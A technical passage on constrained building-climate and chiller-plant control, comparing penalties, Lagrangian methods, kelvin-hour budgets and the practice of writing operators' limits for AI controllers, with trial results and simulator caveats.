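| 11 years | 48.7 (10.1) | 37.8 (0.6) | 40.0 (0.12) |
| 29 years | 47.1 (21.2) | 28.0 (1.6) | 57.2 (0.13) |

The projected policy kept the zones comfortable from the start, so its early training could focus on saving energy. The other two had to learn to maintain comfort from their mistakes, and after six months their comfort loss was still about 150 times higher. Six months of such discomfort is harmless in a simulator but would probably end an experiment in an occupied building.

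The Lagrangian policy became the best performer after about 11 simulated years. Its multiplier kept rising, to 61 in one run and 50 in the other, because the average violation fell below the tolerated level only in training rounds that simulated a nearly empty building. Even so, its comfort loss on the held-out scenarios ended at about five times the tolerated level. A controller that meets an average limit in training may not meet it in other buildings.

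The fixed-penalty policy never learned to keep the zones comfortable, although its penalty weight was four times the shadow price. Chen and colleagues suspect that the training signal was too weak. Every zone received the same reward for the whole building, so one cold zone barely changed the reward. When the Lagrangian policy was trained, the rising multiplier made such failures affect the reward much more.

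After roughly 12 simulated years, the projected policy's energy use and emissions began to climb in both runs, while comfort stayed excellent. Chen and colleagues did not find the cause. They ruled out random exploration, which was decreasing, and the rise did not coincide with restarting the optimiser. The algorithm may have assigned credit to the action the policy proposed rather than the different action the building received.

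If a room needs at least 3 kilowatts, for example, the projection turns requests for 0, 1 and 2 kilowatts into 3. All three requests earn the same reward, so the policy cannot learn which was closest to being right. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the size of each correction. Chen and colleagues trained without this penalty, so we don't know whether it would have prevented the decline. It is also easier to see how aliasing would keep a policy from improving than how it would make one worse.

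All these policies did much worse than the MPC controllers, which plan with a model. On the competition's hidden test buildings, the MPC controllers scored about 0.0118 (lower is better). After 11 simulated years of training, the Lagrangian policy scored 0.0354, the projected policy 0.0499 and the fixed-penalty policy 0.0585.

### What the last kelvin-hours cost

In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) measured the downside of enforcing comfort limits strictly in a simulated Belgian house with a heat pump and floor heating. They tested MPC and two RL algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). They ran each with twelve fixed comfort weights between 0.02 and 2, and then with hard limits. For MPC, they implemented the hard limits as a linear penalty of 1,000, which is above the exact-penalty threshold. For the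 RL algorithms, they used a Lagrangian multiplier capped at 100 and tolerated no violations.

| | Energy, weight 2 | Violation, weight 2 | Energy, hard limit | Violation, hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 2.16 | 6.5 | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC | 2.11 | 13.1 | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG | 2.13 | 14.3 | 2.76 | 12.7 |

Energy use is in kilowatt-hours per square metre and violations are in kelvin-hours, both averaged over three two-week tests. Hard limits raised energy use by 7 percent in MPC and by 33 and 30 percent in the two RL controllers, and every hard-limited controller still broke the limits.

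No controller could have kept the house within its comfort range throughout every test. Some tests began with the house already outside that range, and because the house had no cooling, it could overheat on a sunny day whatever the heat pump did.

The unavoidable violations also drove the multiplier to its cap. With a tolerance of zero, the update becomes

new λ = λ + η × average violation.

A violation is never negative, so λ, the weight on violations, can never fall. Some violation always remained, so λ rose to its cap of 100 in all ten runs. The 30 percent energy increase therefore comes largely from raising the weight from 2 to 100, and a different cap would have given a different figure. When Liebeskind and colleagues trained DDPG with the weight fixed at 100, it used about as much energy as the Lagrangian version.

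Across the twelve weights, the energy needed to avoid one more kelvin-hour rose quickly as the weight increased. At weights between 0.05 and 0.4, it was at most about 0.6 kilowatt-hours for the whole 192-square-metre house. Going from a weight of 2 to the hard limit took about 13 kilowatt-hours per kelvin-hour in MPC, 25 in SAC and 75 in DDPG. Few residents would knowingly pay for that. At the lowest weights, however, MPC did not heat the house at all, and the average temperature error over the two weeks was about 7 °C.

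The house's existing controller used 2.50 kilowatt-hours per square metre and violated the temperature limits by 59 kelvin-hours. Half of that violation occurred in the two hours after a change in the limits, because the controller did not heat in advance. MPC with hard limits used less energy and violated the limits less. The Lagrangian controllers also improved comfort, but they used 11 to 13 percent more energy than the existing controller. The MPC results are somewhat optimistic because it received perfect forecasts, including of the heat that the occupants would give off.

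### Replacing the weight with a budget

Most designers have no principled way to choose a weight. Togashi's 2025 review, *Reward function design in reinforcement learning for HVAC control*, covered 79 studies and, according to Liebeskind and colleagues, found 68 reward structures with weights chosen by trial. *PIRS* (Zaregarizi and Yavari, 2026) summarises the same review as finding that most formulations suit one problem and rarely transfer to other buildings or climates. The 3.9 percent loss on unseen buildings and the much larger loss at a weight of 3,000 are consistent with that finding.

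A carefully chosen weight is also useless if the violation it multiplies is measured incorrectly. Zaregarizi and Yavari based a comfort term on an international standard for how warm people feel. Their simulator did not report indoor air temperature, so they used the outdoor temperature instead. The controller could not affect the outdoor temperature, so no weight on that term could have made it heat or cool a room properly.

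Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, let the user state the acceptable violation directly. A budget of 0.02 kelvin-hours per 15-minute step, for example, is 1.9 kelvin-hours a day, or about two hours at one degree too cold. The controller keeps an account of what it has not yet spent and adjusts the temperature limits it plans with:

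limits loosened by = budget so far − violation so far − safety margin.

With Shi and Jones's settings, each unspent kelvin-hour loosens the limits by 1 °C, up to 1 °C in simulation and 0.5 °C in a real home. When the budget is empty or overdrawn, the controller plans with the nominal limits tightened by the safety margin, which comes from the model's past prediction errors. The Lagrangian update also accumulates the difference between the actual and the tolerated violation, but it changes a weight during training, while the budget changes the limits during operation and so can respond to the actual building.

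In the same simulated Belgian house, violation budgets of 0.020 and 0.050 produced average violations of 0.0198 and 0.0496. The averages stayed close to the budgets with three other prediction models and with most levels of sensor noise and forecast error. A conventional quadratic penalty could reach a similar final average with slightly less energy, but someone first had to find the right weight, and there was a large violation early in the run.

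The budget controller used about a third less energy than the house's standard controller. Most of that saving probably came from being allowed to let the empty house cool to 16 °C, rather than from the budget. The standard controller aimed for 20.5 °C even when the house was empty. Relaxing the budget from 0.02 to 0.05 reduced energy use by only about another 3 percent.

Shi and Jones then ran the controller for three six-day periods in an occupied Swiss house. They set the limits with the residents, who accepted a lower temperature when the sun was shining.

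| Budget per step | Actual violation per step |
|---|---|
| 0.015 | 0.0145 |
| 0.030 | 0.0278 |
| 0.050 | 0.0284 |

The largest budget was not fully used because the weather was mild. Three two-day runs with quadratic penalty weights of 50, 5 and 1 gave violations of 0.0057, 0.0155 and 0.0537. Nobody could have predicted these values from the weights. The runs took place in different weather, so they provide no evidence about energy savings.

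A budget still limits only the average violation, so unused allowance carries over. The 0.050 run ended with about 12 kelvin-hours of unused allowance. If a cold spell had followed, the published formula would have let the controller keep the house half a degree below its limit for more than a day before the allowance ran out. A cap on the carry-over would prevent this.

### Choosing a treatment

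The evidence suggests working through the following steps for each limit.

1. **Decide whether the limit is on a command or on an outcome.** A maximum valve opening or a permitted range of setpoints belongs in the software as a fixed restriction, with no weight. The remaining steps are for outcomes such as temperature or water quality.

2. **Estimate the shadow price.** Run the controller in simulation, then run it again with the limit half a degree tighter. Over a week, that removes 84 kelvin-hours of cold. If the bill rises by $2.52, the shadow price is 3 cents per kelvin-hour. Repeat this for the coldest week, the highest tariff and the leakiest building, because the largest value is the one that matters.

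3. **Compare it with what the limit is worth.** The people who run the plant have to supply that value, and the next section describes how two chiller plants turned their staff's knowledge into written limits. If the limit is worth more than its highest shadow price, use a constraint or a linear penalty several times above that price. If it is worth less, use a penalty equal to its actual worth and accept the violations.

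4. **Check whether a model can predict the outcome in time.** A constraint on the next five minutes suits a room heated by air. It does not suit ammonia in a treatment works, which responds over hours, so there the constraint has to cover the whole response. If no model is good enough, train a Lagrangian policy in a simulator and examine its worst hours and worst rooms as well as its average. For effects as slow as the loss of microbes, it is safer to constrain something fast that protects them, such as a minimum level of dissolved oxygen.

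5. **Find out how much violation is unavoidable.** Run the controller in simulation with energy free, and whatever violation remains is the least the equipment can achieve. A Lagrangian tolerance has to be above this amount, or the multiplier will climb to its cap.

6. **Write down what happens when the limit cannot be met.** A sensible default is to minimise the violation first and the cost second, as Chen and colleagues did. If several limits conflict, rank them, so that a controller short of cooling lets an office get warm before a server room. Where people can tolerate small lapses, a kelvin-hour budget lets them say how much, as long as it also caps the depth of each lapse.

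Some limits, such as the maximum safe pressure in a pipe, must hold even when the model is wrong. None of these treatments is enough for such limits, which need separate logic that can override the controller while it runs.

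## Turning operators' knowledge into written constraints: two chiller plants

A constraint can protect a plant only if someone has written it down. Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane, prepared the chiller trials mentioned in earlier sections at two sites. One was a university plant that cooled several buildings, and the other was a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Neither site had a list of limits for an AI to respect, so the engineers drew one up with the facility managers and kept correcting it while the AI was running.

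### What the AI could read and set

As the first section described, the AI chose 12 settings every five minutes to minimise the plant's energy use. The 50 measurements it read were a selection from 176. These were the settings at one of the sites:

| Part of the plant | Settings | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|
| Chillers | Water temperature at each of three chillers | 40–52 °F |
| | Number running | 0–3 |
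| Condenser water | Number of cooling towers | 1–3 |
| | Cooling-tower temperature | 40–100 °F |
| | Pump flow | 700–5,400 gallons a minute |
| | Number of pumps | 1–3 |
| Chilled water | Pressure difference | 12.5–20 psi |
| | Number of pumps | 1–3 |
| Cooling without refrigeration | Number of chillers in this mode | 0–3 |
| | Water temperature | 42–52 °F |

Fifty-nine limits applied to the settings. For example, a chiller's setpoint might be capped at 42 °F, which the software could guarantee by never proposing anything higher. Another 24 limits applied to what the plant did afterwards, such as a requirement that a supply-water sensor never read above 45 °F.

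Small violations of these outcome limits were acceptable, so the limits would normally be written as penalties. But Luo and colleagues found it very hard to decide how large the penalty for each violation should be, and nobody could guarantee a future sensor reading. They settled on a controller that obeyed the limits whenever its predictions were correct, and relied on manual adjustments when it violated them.

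### One five-minute decision

The controller searches through possible actions instead of using a network that outputs one directly. It has about a minute to finish the search, which works in much the same way as that of an earlier system for Google's data centres.

1. The software generates combinations of settings that satisfy all the action limits. With only four values for each continuous setting, the table above allows about 7 million combinations. The limits cut this to around 100,000. Most are close to the current settings, for fine adjustment, and a few are further away.
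2. Ten neural networks predict what each combination would do over the next 15 minutes. They predict the plant's average power and the highest or lowest value that each limited measurement will reach. The networks share a design but start from different random weights and see the data in different orders, so they tend to disagree where there is little data.
3. The software discards every combination whose average prediction is beyond a limit or within one standard deviation of it.
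4. It usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted power, after adding one standard deviation to each prediction. In 5 percent of decisions, or about 14 a day, it explores. It then subtracts the standard deviation, which favours uncertain options, and chooses at random with a preference for the better scores.

Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45 °F and the search has three candidates. The networks' standard deviation follows each prediction.

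| Candidate | Peak water temperature | Plant power |
|---|---|---|
| A | 44.6 ± 0.3 °F | 400 ± 5 kW |
| B | 44.4 ± 0.4 °F | 396 ± 15 kW |
| C | 44.5 ± 0.7 °F | 380 ± 5 kW |

Candidate C uses the least power, but the software discards it because 44.5 + 0.7 is above 45. On an ordinary step, the software chooses A over B because 405 is lower than 411. On an exploring step, it is more likely to choose B, because B's power could be as low as 381 kilowatts and trying it would give the networks data on whether it is.

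Penalising disagreement matters more when the search is this large, because the lowest of 100,000 predictions is likely to be one that the networks have underestimated. But the penalty does not protect against errors that all ten networks share, as they can if the load jumps because a conference has started.

### Why the managers could not list every limit

According to Luo and colleagues, facility managers could easily tell whether a given situation broke a limit, but it was very difficult to list all the limits in advance precisely enough for software to use. The managers had never needed such a list, because the existing rules kept the plant within a narrow range of situations.

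Some of the limits also move. One of them had this form:

t ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)(o − l₂) / (h₂ − l₂))))

Here t is a measured temperature, and the other symbols are either measurements or values that the manager can change. The formula makes sense as a sliding limit. Suppose that t is the chilled-water temperature and o the outdoor temperature. A manager would probably just say that the water has to be colder in hot weather. The formula needs numbers, so suppose the manager wants water at 48 °F when it is 60 °F outside and at 42 °F when it is 80 °F outside, with 3 °F of tolerance and never above 50 °F. The limit is then 50 °F when it is 60 °F outside, 48 °F when it is 70 °F and 45 °F when it is 80 °F.

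Other limits exist for reasons unrelated to cooling or energy. The standard control rules for chiller plants published by ASHRAE (2021), the American society of heating and cooling engineers, include several such limits. Under one rule, the controller checks at 1:00 every night whether the condenser pumps have run for at least 20 minutes in the past 36 hours. If they haven't, and all of them are off, it runs one for 20 minutes to support water treatment. An AI that minimised energy would not do this unless someone told it to.

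The same rules require the water leaving the condenser to be warmer than the chilled water by a minimum amount, because most chillers need a certain pressure difference to work. This limit matters more under AI control because the AI saved energy in the trials partly by running the cooling towers harder, which made the condenser water colder than under the existing rules and brought the temperature difference closer to the minimum.

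Writing a limit correctly also depends on the sensor data. Luo and colleagues found sensors that were stuck, gave impossible readings or used different units from the written limits. An upper limit of 45 °F has no effect if it is entered as 45 and the sensor reports Celsius, because chilled water at 45 °F reads about 7. The engineers turned the problems from the first site into a checklist, which made work at the second site much quicker.

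### When the limits leave no permitted action

At some steps in the trials, the search found no combination of settings that satisfied all the limits, even though each limit had seemed reasonable on its own. The engineers then had to find out which limits conflicted and ask Trane and the managers which were really necessary.

A made-up example shows how such a conflict can escape notice on paper:

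- The number of condenser pumps must match the number of chillers, as it does in ASHRAE's rules.
- Each running pump must move at least 1,500 gallons a minute.
- Total condenser flow must not exceed 2,800 gallons a minute.
- The chilled-water setpoint must be at least 40 °F.

The limits are compatible when one chiller is running. When a second starts, the first two limits require a flow of at least 3,000 gallons a minute, which the third does not allow. In mild weather, the plant might run on one chiller for weeks before anyone noticed the conflict.

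With 59 limits, the cause of a conflict is hard to find by inspection. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) describes a standard remedy, which is to find an irreducible infeasible subsystem. This is a set of limits that conflict but would stop conflicting if any one of them were removed. The simplest method removes the limits one at a time. If there is still no permitted action, that limit isn't needed to explain the conflict and stays out. If an action becomes available, the limit goes back in. In the example, the temperature limit stays out and the other three go back. Searching a list of 59 takes 59 checks and finds only one conflict, so an engineer has to fix it and search again.

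The outcome limits can also rule out every candidate, in which case the written limits may be fine. When the plant is in an unfamiliar state, the networks can disagree so widely that every candidate falls within the safety margin. Relaxing a limit would then be the wrong response. To check whether the margin is the cause, the engineer can set it to zero and see whether any candidates come back.

The existing rules took over if the search found nothing, if the AI broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount, or if either the AI team or the building-controls provider was uncomfortable with what the AI was doing. Trane then had to flip a switch to give control back to the AI, as it did to start it. The building's own software also checked each command and could change it before it reached the equipment.

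### Limits that are too tight and limits that are missing

Luo and colleagues regularly compared the AI's decisions with those of the existing rules. Several times they found that the rules had taken an action that the AI would also have chosen if a limit had not prevented it. In these cases the limit was stricter than the practice it was supposed to describe, so they worked with Trane to relax it. In other cases, a limit was so tight that both the AI and the rules kept breaking it.

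These discoveries were all of limits that were too strict, probably because such limits are easier to notice. They lead to a search that finds no allowed option, a handover, or a visible difference from the old rules. A missing limit gives no warning before the AI does something harmful, and until then it may even look like a saving. Old records can show that a limit is too strict, but not that one is missing. For example, if the existing rules never made the condenser water very cold, the records don't show what happens when it is.

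The best way to find missing limits is to show the managers each action the AI proposes before it is carried out, since they are good at recognising violations. The most useful proposals to show are those that differ most from anything in the records.

Software can also try to learn the limits from people's behaviour. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) describes methods that infer them from demonstrations or from people's choices between demonstrations. In a chiller plant, the natural demonstrations are logs of the plant running under its existing rules, but those rules repeated the same settings for months. A program could easily infer that all other settings were forbidden, which would make any saving impossible.

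Corrections may suit managers better. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024), a person only indicates the direction in which the controller should change its action, as a manager does by saying "colder than that". Each correction rules out some of the possible limits, and the method has a proven bound on how many corrections it needs. It can also report that no limit of the assumed form fits the corrections. In a slow plant, however, the manager may not know that a correction was needed until the building is already humid.

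### Decisions that last for hours or weeks

The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, which was long enough for most of the settings. Luo and colleagues used a fixed window instead of a discount factor, partly because facility managers found it easier to understand.

The AI could predict only 15 minutes ahead, which was not far enough to decide how many chillers to run. To prevent wear, one limit allowed chillers to switch on or off no more than once every two hours, so before turning one off, the AI would have had to predict whether the rest could carry the load for that long. The team therefore wrote rules by hand for the number of chillers, based on engineering knowledge and past data, and let the AI choose the other settings to suit that number. Choosing the order in which the chillers took turns required predictions weeks ahead, so the AI did not control it.

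The savings therefore came from a combination of learned and hand-written control. This arrangement also limited what the AI could find. Starting a second chiller increases power use at a load of about 200 tons of cooling (700 kilowatts) but reduces it at about 800 tons, so how many chillers to run is probably one of the more valuable decisions in the plant.

Some of the same researchers tried to have an AI learn this decision in a simulator. In *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Wong, Dutta and colleagues (2022) wanted two chillers to run one at a time, swapping every few hours. Their reward included a balance score, which is 0 if only one chiller has run so far and 1 if both have run equally. The balance score was worth up to 30 points per five-minute step, while saving energy was worth at most 4.

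A standard RL algorithm learned to switch the chillers on and off every five minutes. This raised the balance score almost immediately, whereas a sensible controller that ran the first chiller for four hours scored zero for balance until it swapped. Rapid switching earned the higher total reward, even though it damages real chillers. The team had also tried penalising frequent switching in the reward, but the algorithms then struggled to learn anything useful.

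Splitting the task between two programs worked better. The first decided which chillers to run, and the second then set temperatures for between five minutes and four hours. Together they switched chillers every few hours and used 10 percent less energy than the single program. But the reward still did not forbid rapid switching. A written limit of one switch every two hours would have prevented it without a weight to tune.

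*A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) uses a different approach to control four chillers at an Australian university. The framework forecasts cooling demand and plans 24 hours ahead, long enough to cover a two-hour switching limit. Its reward encourages the controller to respect limits and ranks them by priority, so the designers still have to rank them correctly.

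### Testing whether a model understands the controls

Luo and colleagues also used operators' knowledge to test the prediction networks. They checked cases where they already knew roughly what should happen, to catch models that ignored the settings (the problem described in the first section).

In one test, they took a recorded moment with two chillers running, changed only the number of chillers to one, and looked at how the predicted power changed. At a low load, power should fall, but the early models predicted no change. In another, they moved a chiller's setpoint half a degree up or down from 42 °F and compared the predicted change in energy use with the expected one.

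The engineers collected a few dozen such relationships, confirmed each against past data, and generated many tests from them. They scaled the errors so that different quantities could be compared, then averaged them into a single score, which became the main basis for deciding whether to deploy a new model.

To improve the score, they gave each group of predictions only the inputs that should affect it. They accepted that this sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error. Even then, the model could not learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use. They solved this by training only on data from the AI's operation, although there was about ten times as much data from the old rules. Their explanation is that the old rules changed settings in such fixed patterns that the model could not separate one setting's effect from another's.

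A model can pass these tests and still be wrong about anything the engineers did not think to test. The expected answers also came from expert judgement and past data, so a model that correctly predicted a real exception would lose points. The tests still seem worthwhile for a plant with so little data, because they catch models that ignore the controls.

### A limit of 45 °F and a setpoint of 47 °F

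At times, the AI aimed for the warmest chilled water allowed, which saves chiller energy. The limit was 45 °F, measured by a sensor in the shared supply pipe. Each chiller used its own sensor to reach its setpoint, and one of these read 2 °F higher than the pipe sensor. When that chiller's setpoint was 45 °F, the pipe sensor therefore showed only 43 °F. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, so that the pipe sensor showed 45 °F.

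Luo and colleagues present this as a useful correction for a badly calibrated sensor, but that depends on which sensor was wrong.

| | True water temperature at a setpoint of 45 °F | True water temperature at a setpoint of 47 °F |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe sensor is right | 43 °F | 45 °F |
| Chiller sensor is right | 45 °F | 47 °F |
| Each is wrong by 1 °F, in opposite directions | 44 °F | 46 °F |

The lower setpoint meets the limit in all three cases, but the higher one meets it only in the first. With the higher setpoint, the AI breaks the limit in the other two cases, although every record shows that it complied. Its training data cannot reveal this, because the limit and the result that the networks learn to predict are both based on the pipe sensor's readings.

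Ordinary maintenance might not find the error either. CanadaBuys' *Calibration and Maintenance Checks for Recommissioning* (2019), a Canadian government document, accepts supply-water sensors within 1 °F of the true value, so two sensors could differ by 2 °F and both pass. The document calls for checking the chillers' sensors every year but the shared loop's sensor only every two years, although a shared-loop sensor defined the limit here.

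Automatic fault detection does better. CopperTree Analytics' *Chilled Water System* describes a rule that compares a chiller's reading with the reading in the shared pipe. By default, it raises an alert if they differ by more than 1 °C (1.8 °F) for over two hours in a day, so a 2 °F gap lasting that long would trigger it. ASHRAE's rules include a similar check, but only when a single chiller is running, because with several running the shared pipe carries a mixture. The alert shows only that the sensors disagree, so someone still has to go to the pipe with a third thermometer to find out which is wrong.

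Repairing the chiller's sensor creates a further risk, because a setpoint of 47 °F will suddenly produce water at 47 °F. The networks retrained every day, but on all the data collected so far, so they might take time to unlearn the old difference between the setpoint and the actual water temperature. Pausing the AI after a recalibration, or at least capping its setpoints at the nominal limit for a while, would avoid this.

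Sensor errors are often less serious. Saad Saoud (2026), in *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing*, simulated a ventilation controller that turned up the fans when carbon dioxide reached a threshold. With sensors drifting at eight times the normal rate, its decisions differed from those of a controller with perfect information 7 percent of the time, but air quality, energy use and comfort hardly changed. Those errors were random and could go in either direction. The error in the chiller case was more serious because it was constant and the AI deliberately ran right up to the limit, which used up a margin that the old setpoint had left by accident.

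### What the trials found

At each site, the AI and the existing rules alternated daily for three months. Luo and colleagues excluded the two hours after each handover so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's results. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time the plant had spent in each group.

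The AI used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes the 9 percent saving to the university and the 13 percent saving to the mixed-use building. The AI kept within the outcome limits about as often as the existing rules did. This is the study's evidence on comfort, and its reliability depends on the quality of the list of limits and the sensors used to check them.

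Daily alternation makes this stronger evidence than a comparison with last year's bills, but several things could shift the figures:

- **Weather:** The AI saved most in cool weather and at low load. When it was hot, the machines were running close to capacity and left it fewer choices. The trials took place between seasons, so the saving over a full summer could be smaller. For example, if the AI saved 15 percent in cool hours and 5 percent in hot ones, a trial with 70 percent cool hours would show 12 percent, and a summer with 30 percent would show 8 percent.
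- **The comparison:** Trane had tuned the existing rules before the trials began. A plant with neglected rules would probably save more, although some of that saving would be available from tuning alone.
- **The boundary:** The figures cover the chiller plant. Warmer chilled water can make the fans in the building's air handlers work harder, and any extra fan energy would fall outside the measurement.
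- **Carry-over:** Two hours may be too short if the AI left the building slightly warmer at the end of its day, because the existing rules would then have to remove that heat.

The savings at one site grew during the trial. More data, software fixes and autumn weather could all explain this, and the trial cannot separate their effects. The team also did not run ablations, which remove one component at a time to measure its contribution. Testing each version would have required weeks of varied weather. We therefore know that the whole system saved energy, but not how much of the saving depended on the limits, the tests, the hand-written chiller rules or the learning algorithm.

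### Eliciting limits at another plant

Two methods from safety engineering can make the first conversations with operators more systematic. One is described in *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026). It starts with the losses people want to prevent, then works back to the conditions that could cause them, the control actions that could create those conditions, and finally limits on those actions. The process repeats as testing reveals new problems. The paper's example is a simulated delivery drone, but the same order suits a plant because operators find it easier to describe a loss, such as a flooded basement, than to write a limit as an inequality.

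*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) adds a checklist for each action. Applied to switching off a chiller, it might produce these answers:

| What if the AI… | Possible answer from an operator |
|---|---|
| never does it? | Two chillers run at light load and waste power. |
| does it to the wrong machine? | The remaining chiller is too small. |
| does it at the wrong time? | The load rises an hour later and we can't restart yet. |
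| does it in the wrong order? | The pump stops before the chiller has shut down. |
| leaves it off too long? | The other chiller gets all the wear. |
| turns it back on too soon? | Frequent starts damage it. |

The experience of the chiller trials suggests how to turn such answers into a list that works:

1. Collect the limits that already exist on paper, including the current control rules and the manufacturers' manuals. Ask why each one is there, because the reason shows whether it still applies under a different controller.

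2. Go through every setting with the checklist, separately for each operating mode. Then show the operators records of unusual days and ask what they would have objected to.

3. Write each limit as an inequality that names the sensor, its units, the period it covers and the person who can change it. Note how far ahead the controller would have to predict in order to respect it. If that is further than its models can see, give the decision to a fixed rule or leave it with the operators.

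4. Run several months of old data through the list. Wherever the existing rules broke a limit, ask the manager whether the limit is wrong or the plant was.

5. Check that at least one action is permitted in every mode, with every possible number of machines running and in the most extreme weather on record. Where none is, find the smallest conflicting set and let the manager decide which limit gives way.

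6. For every sensor that defines an important limit, find a second measurement that can contradict it, and decide what the controller should do when they disagree. Until someone has checked which is right, it should obey the limit according to both.

7. Let the AI propose actions without carrying them out. Review the cases where the old rules did something it was forbidden to do, which may reveal limits that are too tight, and the cases where it wants to do something the plant has never done, which may reveal limits that are missing.

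8. Keep a dated record of every change to the list. If someone relaxes a limit halfway through a trial, the savings before and after that date come from different specifications.

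## Training and testing a controller before it acts

Limits rule out some bad decisions, but the controller still has to learn which of the remaining decisions are good. Learning by trial and error on a working plant could take years and would upset the people who depend on it. Developers therefore use a physics simulator, recordings of past operation, or a short experiment within narrow limits. Data-centre operators have tried all three methods, and each method can make a bad policy seem effective.

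### Physics simulators

A physics simulator calculates a building's response from its geometry, materials and equipment, so it can cover conditions missing from the building's operating records, such as extreme weather. Since 2021, Meta has used one to train a controller for data centres cooled with outdoor air. The controller sets how much air the fans push into the server halls. In hot or dry weather, the cooling system first evaporates water into that air. The training software starts from situations in the operating records and tries different airflows in the simulator, which predicts the resulting temperatures, air pressures and energy use. The software then keeps the airflows that earn the best rewards and trains the controller to imitate them.

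In one pilot region, the controller cut supply-fan energy by 20 percent and water use by 4 percent on average, and temperatures stayed within their limits. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of fan speed, so supplying about 7 percent less air would save 20 percent. Meta doesn't explain how it calculated the savings. The energy figure excludes the servers' own fans, so the net saving was smaller if those fans sped up to compensate.

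To check the simulator, Meta replayed a severe winter storm that hit one of its Texas data centres in February 2021. For the 15 days simulated, the simulator received only the outdoor conditions, server load, and setpoints for air temperature and airflow. Its predicted supply-air temperature was off by an average of 0.5 °F (0.3 °C). On 24 randomly chosen dates in the same year, the average error was 1.3 °F (0.7 °C).

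Those errors are small, but even a crude model might predict the supply air well, because the building's own control loop holds it near its setpoint. The simulator also reproduced how far the dampers that mix hot and cold air had to move, which is harder. But the replay used the recorded airflow, so it did not test how well the simulator predicts the effects of supplying less air than usual, which the training depended on.

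### Easy tests and missing details

Even an accurate simulator can make a bad policy look good if the test is too easy. In *Quantifying the Energy Floor*, Li and Zhang (2026) used a calibrated simulator of a Californian office building on a mild July day. They compared the usual schedule and a trained RL controller with a program that ignored every sensor and always commanded the lowest settings.

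| Controller | Cost for the day | Comfort violations |
|---|---|---|
| Existing schedule | $41.27 | None |
| RL controller | $37.18 | None |
| Always the lowest settings | $35.51 | None |

The third program scores best in the July test, even though it would probably leave the building too cold on a cold winter day. The RL controller's 10 percent saving in the same test therefore doesn't show that it controls the building well. Running a few trivial policies like the third program through every test takes little effort and shows whether the test distinguishes good control from bad.

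A programming error was also hard to notice on the mild day. The simulator applied a discount factor of 0.9 and the learning software applied another of 0.99, so the controller used their product, 0.891. This shortened its planning horizon from 8.3 hours to 46 minutes. Because the day required almost no planning, correcting the error changed its cost by less than 1 percent.

Simulations also leave out things that happen in real buildings. Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, trained a controller in a simulation of a house and then ran it in the real house while people lived there. The valve relays sometimes lost their Wi-Fi connection inside a metal cabinet, so a command could arrive one half-hour time step late. Sun shining through a large glass wall often overheated the living area. Residents changed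 the thermostat, saw no quick response from the slow floor heating, and changed it again.

Humidity was among the inputs that most influenced the controller's decisions, but the simulator had not included shower steam escaping through open bathroom doors. Two of the expected sensor readings were also unavailable, so Manjavacas and colleagues revised the simulator and retrained the controller. It then kept the rooms within their comfort range with few lapses, but only in mild weather from late winter to early spring. They did not compare it with another controller in the house, so the evidence of energy savings comes entirely from simulation.

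The simulator also has to include the lower-level control loops that carry out the controller's setpoints. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues simulated an ordinary PI loop that stayed active while the heating was off overnight. Its integral term grew for eight hours, so after the restart the valve stayed fully open and the room overshot its target by more than 6 °C. A simulator that assumes every setpoint is reached would not reproduce this overshoot, and neither would a test without a restart.

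Choosing the best of many policies adds another bias. Suppose 20 policies are equally good, and the simulator misjudges each one's energy use by a random error with a standard deviation of 2 percent. The best of them will appear to save nearly 4 percent. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, selected policies in a simulator of a real data centre. They reported a saving of 4.09 percent, which is a simulator result, although the abstract refers to a real-world cooling system. The second-best strategy saved 3.08 percent, and the simulator's average error for the cooling plant's power was 1.86 percent, so the ranking of the two is uncertain. Testing the chosen policy in a second, separately built simulator would show how much of its advantage came from the first simulator's errors.

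### Recorded operation

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy entirely on past records, so it does not require a simulator. The danger is that the learning algorithm may overestimate the return of actions that the records do not contain. If the old controller always ran a fan at 60 to 80 percent, the algorithm may estimate a very high return for running it at 20 percent, and no recorded outcome corrects the estimate. The policy then picks 20 percent because that setting has the highest estimated return.

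Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, limited this problem by training the policy to maximise

λ × estimated return − (proposed action − recorded action)² − inconsistency.

The second term keeps the policy close to what the old controller did. The third term comes from a learned model of the server room that predicts changes both forwards and backwards in time. If the two predictions disagree for an action, the model probably doesn't represent that action's effects well, so the term lowers the action's score. The constant λ sets the weight of the estimated return relative to the two penalties.

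The policy controlled fans and chilled-water valves in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. Its training data covered 20 months in one room and 15 months in the other, at five-minute intervals. The operator first let it control four of the 10 or 11 cooling units in each room, then six, then all of them. The policy ran for more than 2,000 hours during 2024.

Zhan and colleagues found that the cooling units' energy use, as a share of the servers', was 14 to 21 percent lower than under the old controllers. In one room, the share fell from about 4.4 to 3.4 percent, a saving of about 1 percent of the servers' electricity. These figures leave out the chillers, which may have had to work harder because the policy slowed the fans and opened the water valves slightly further. Short before-and-after tests found no clear change in water temperature or pump speed, which is reassuring,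 but neither measures the chillers' power.

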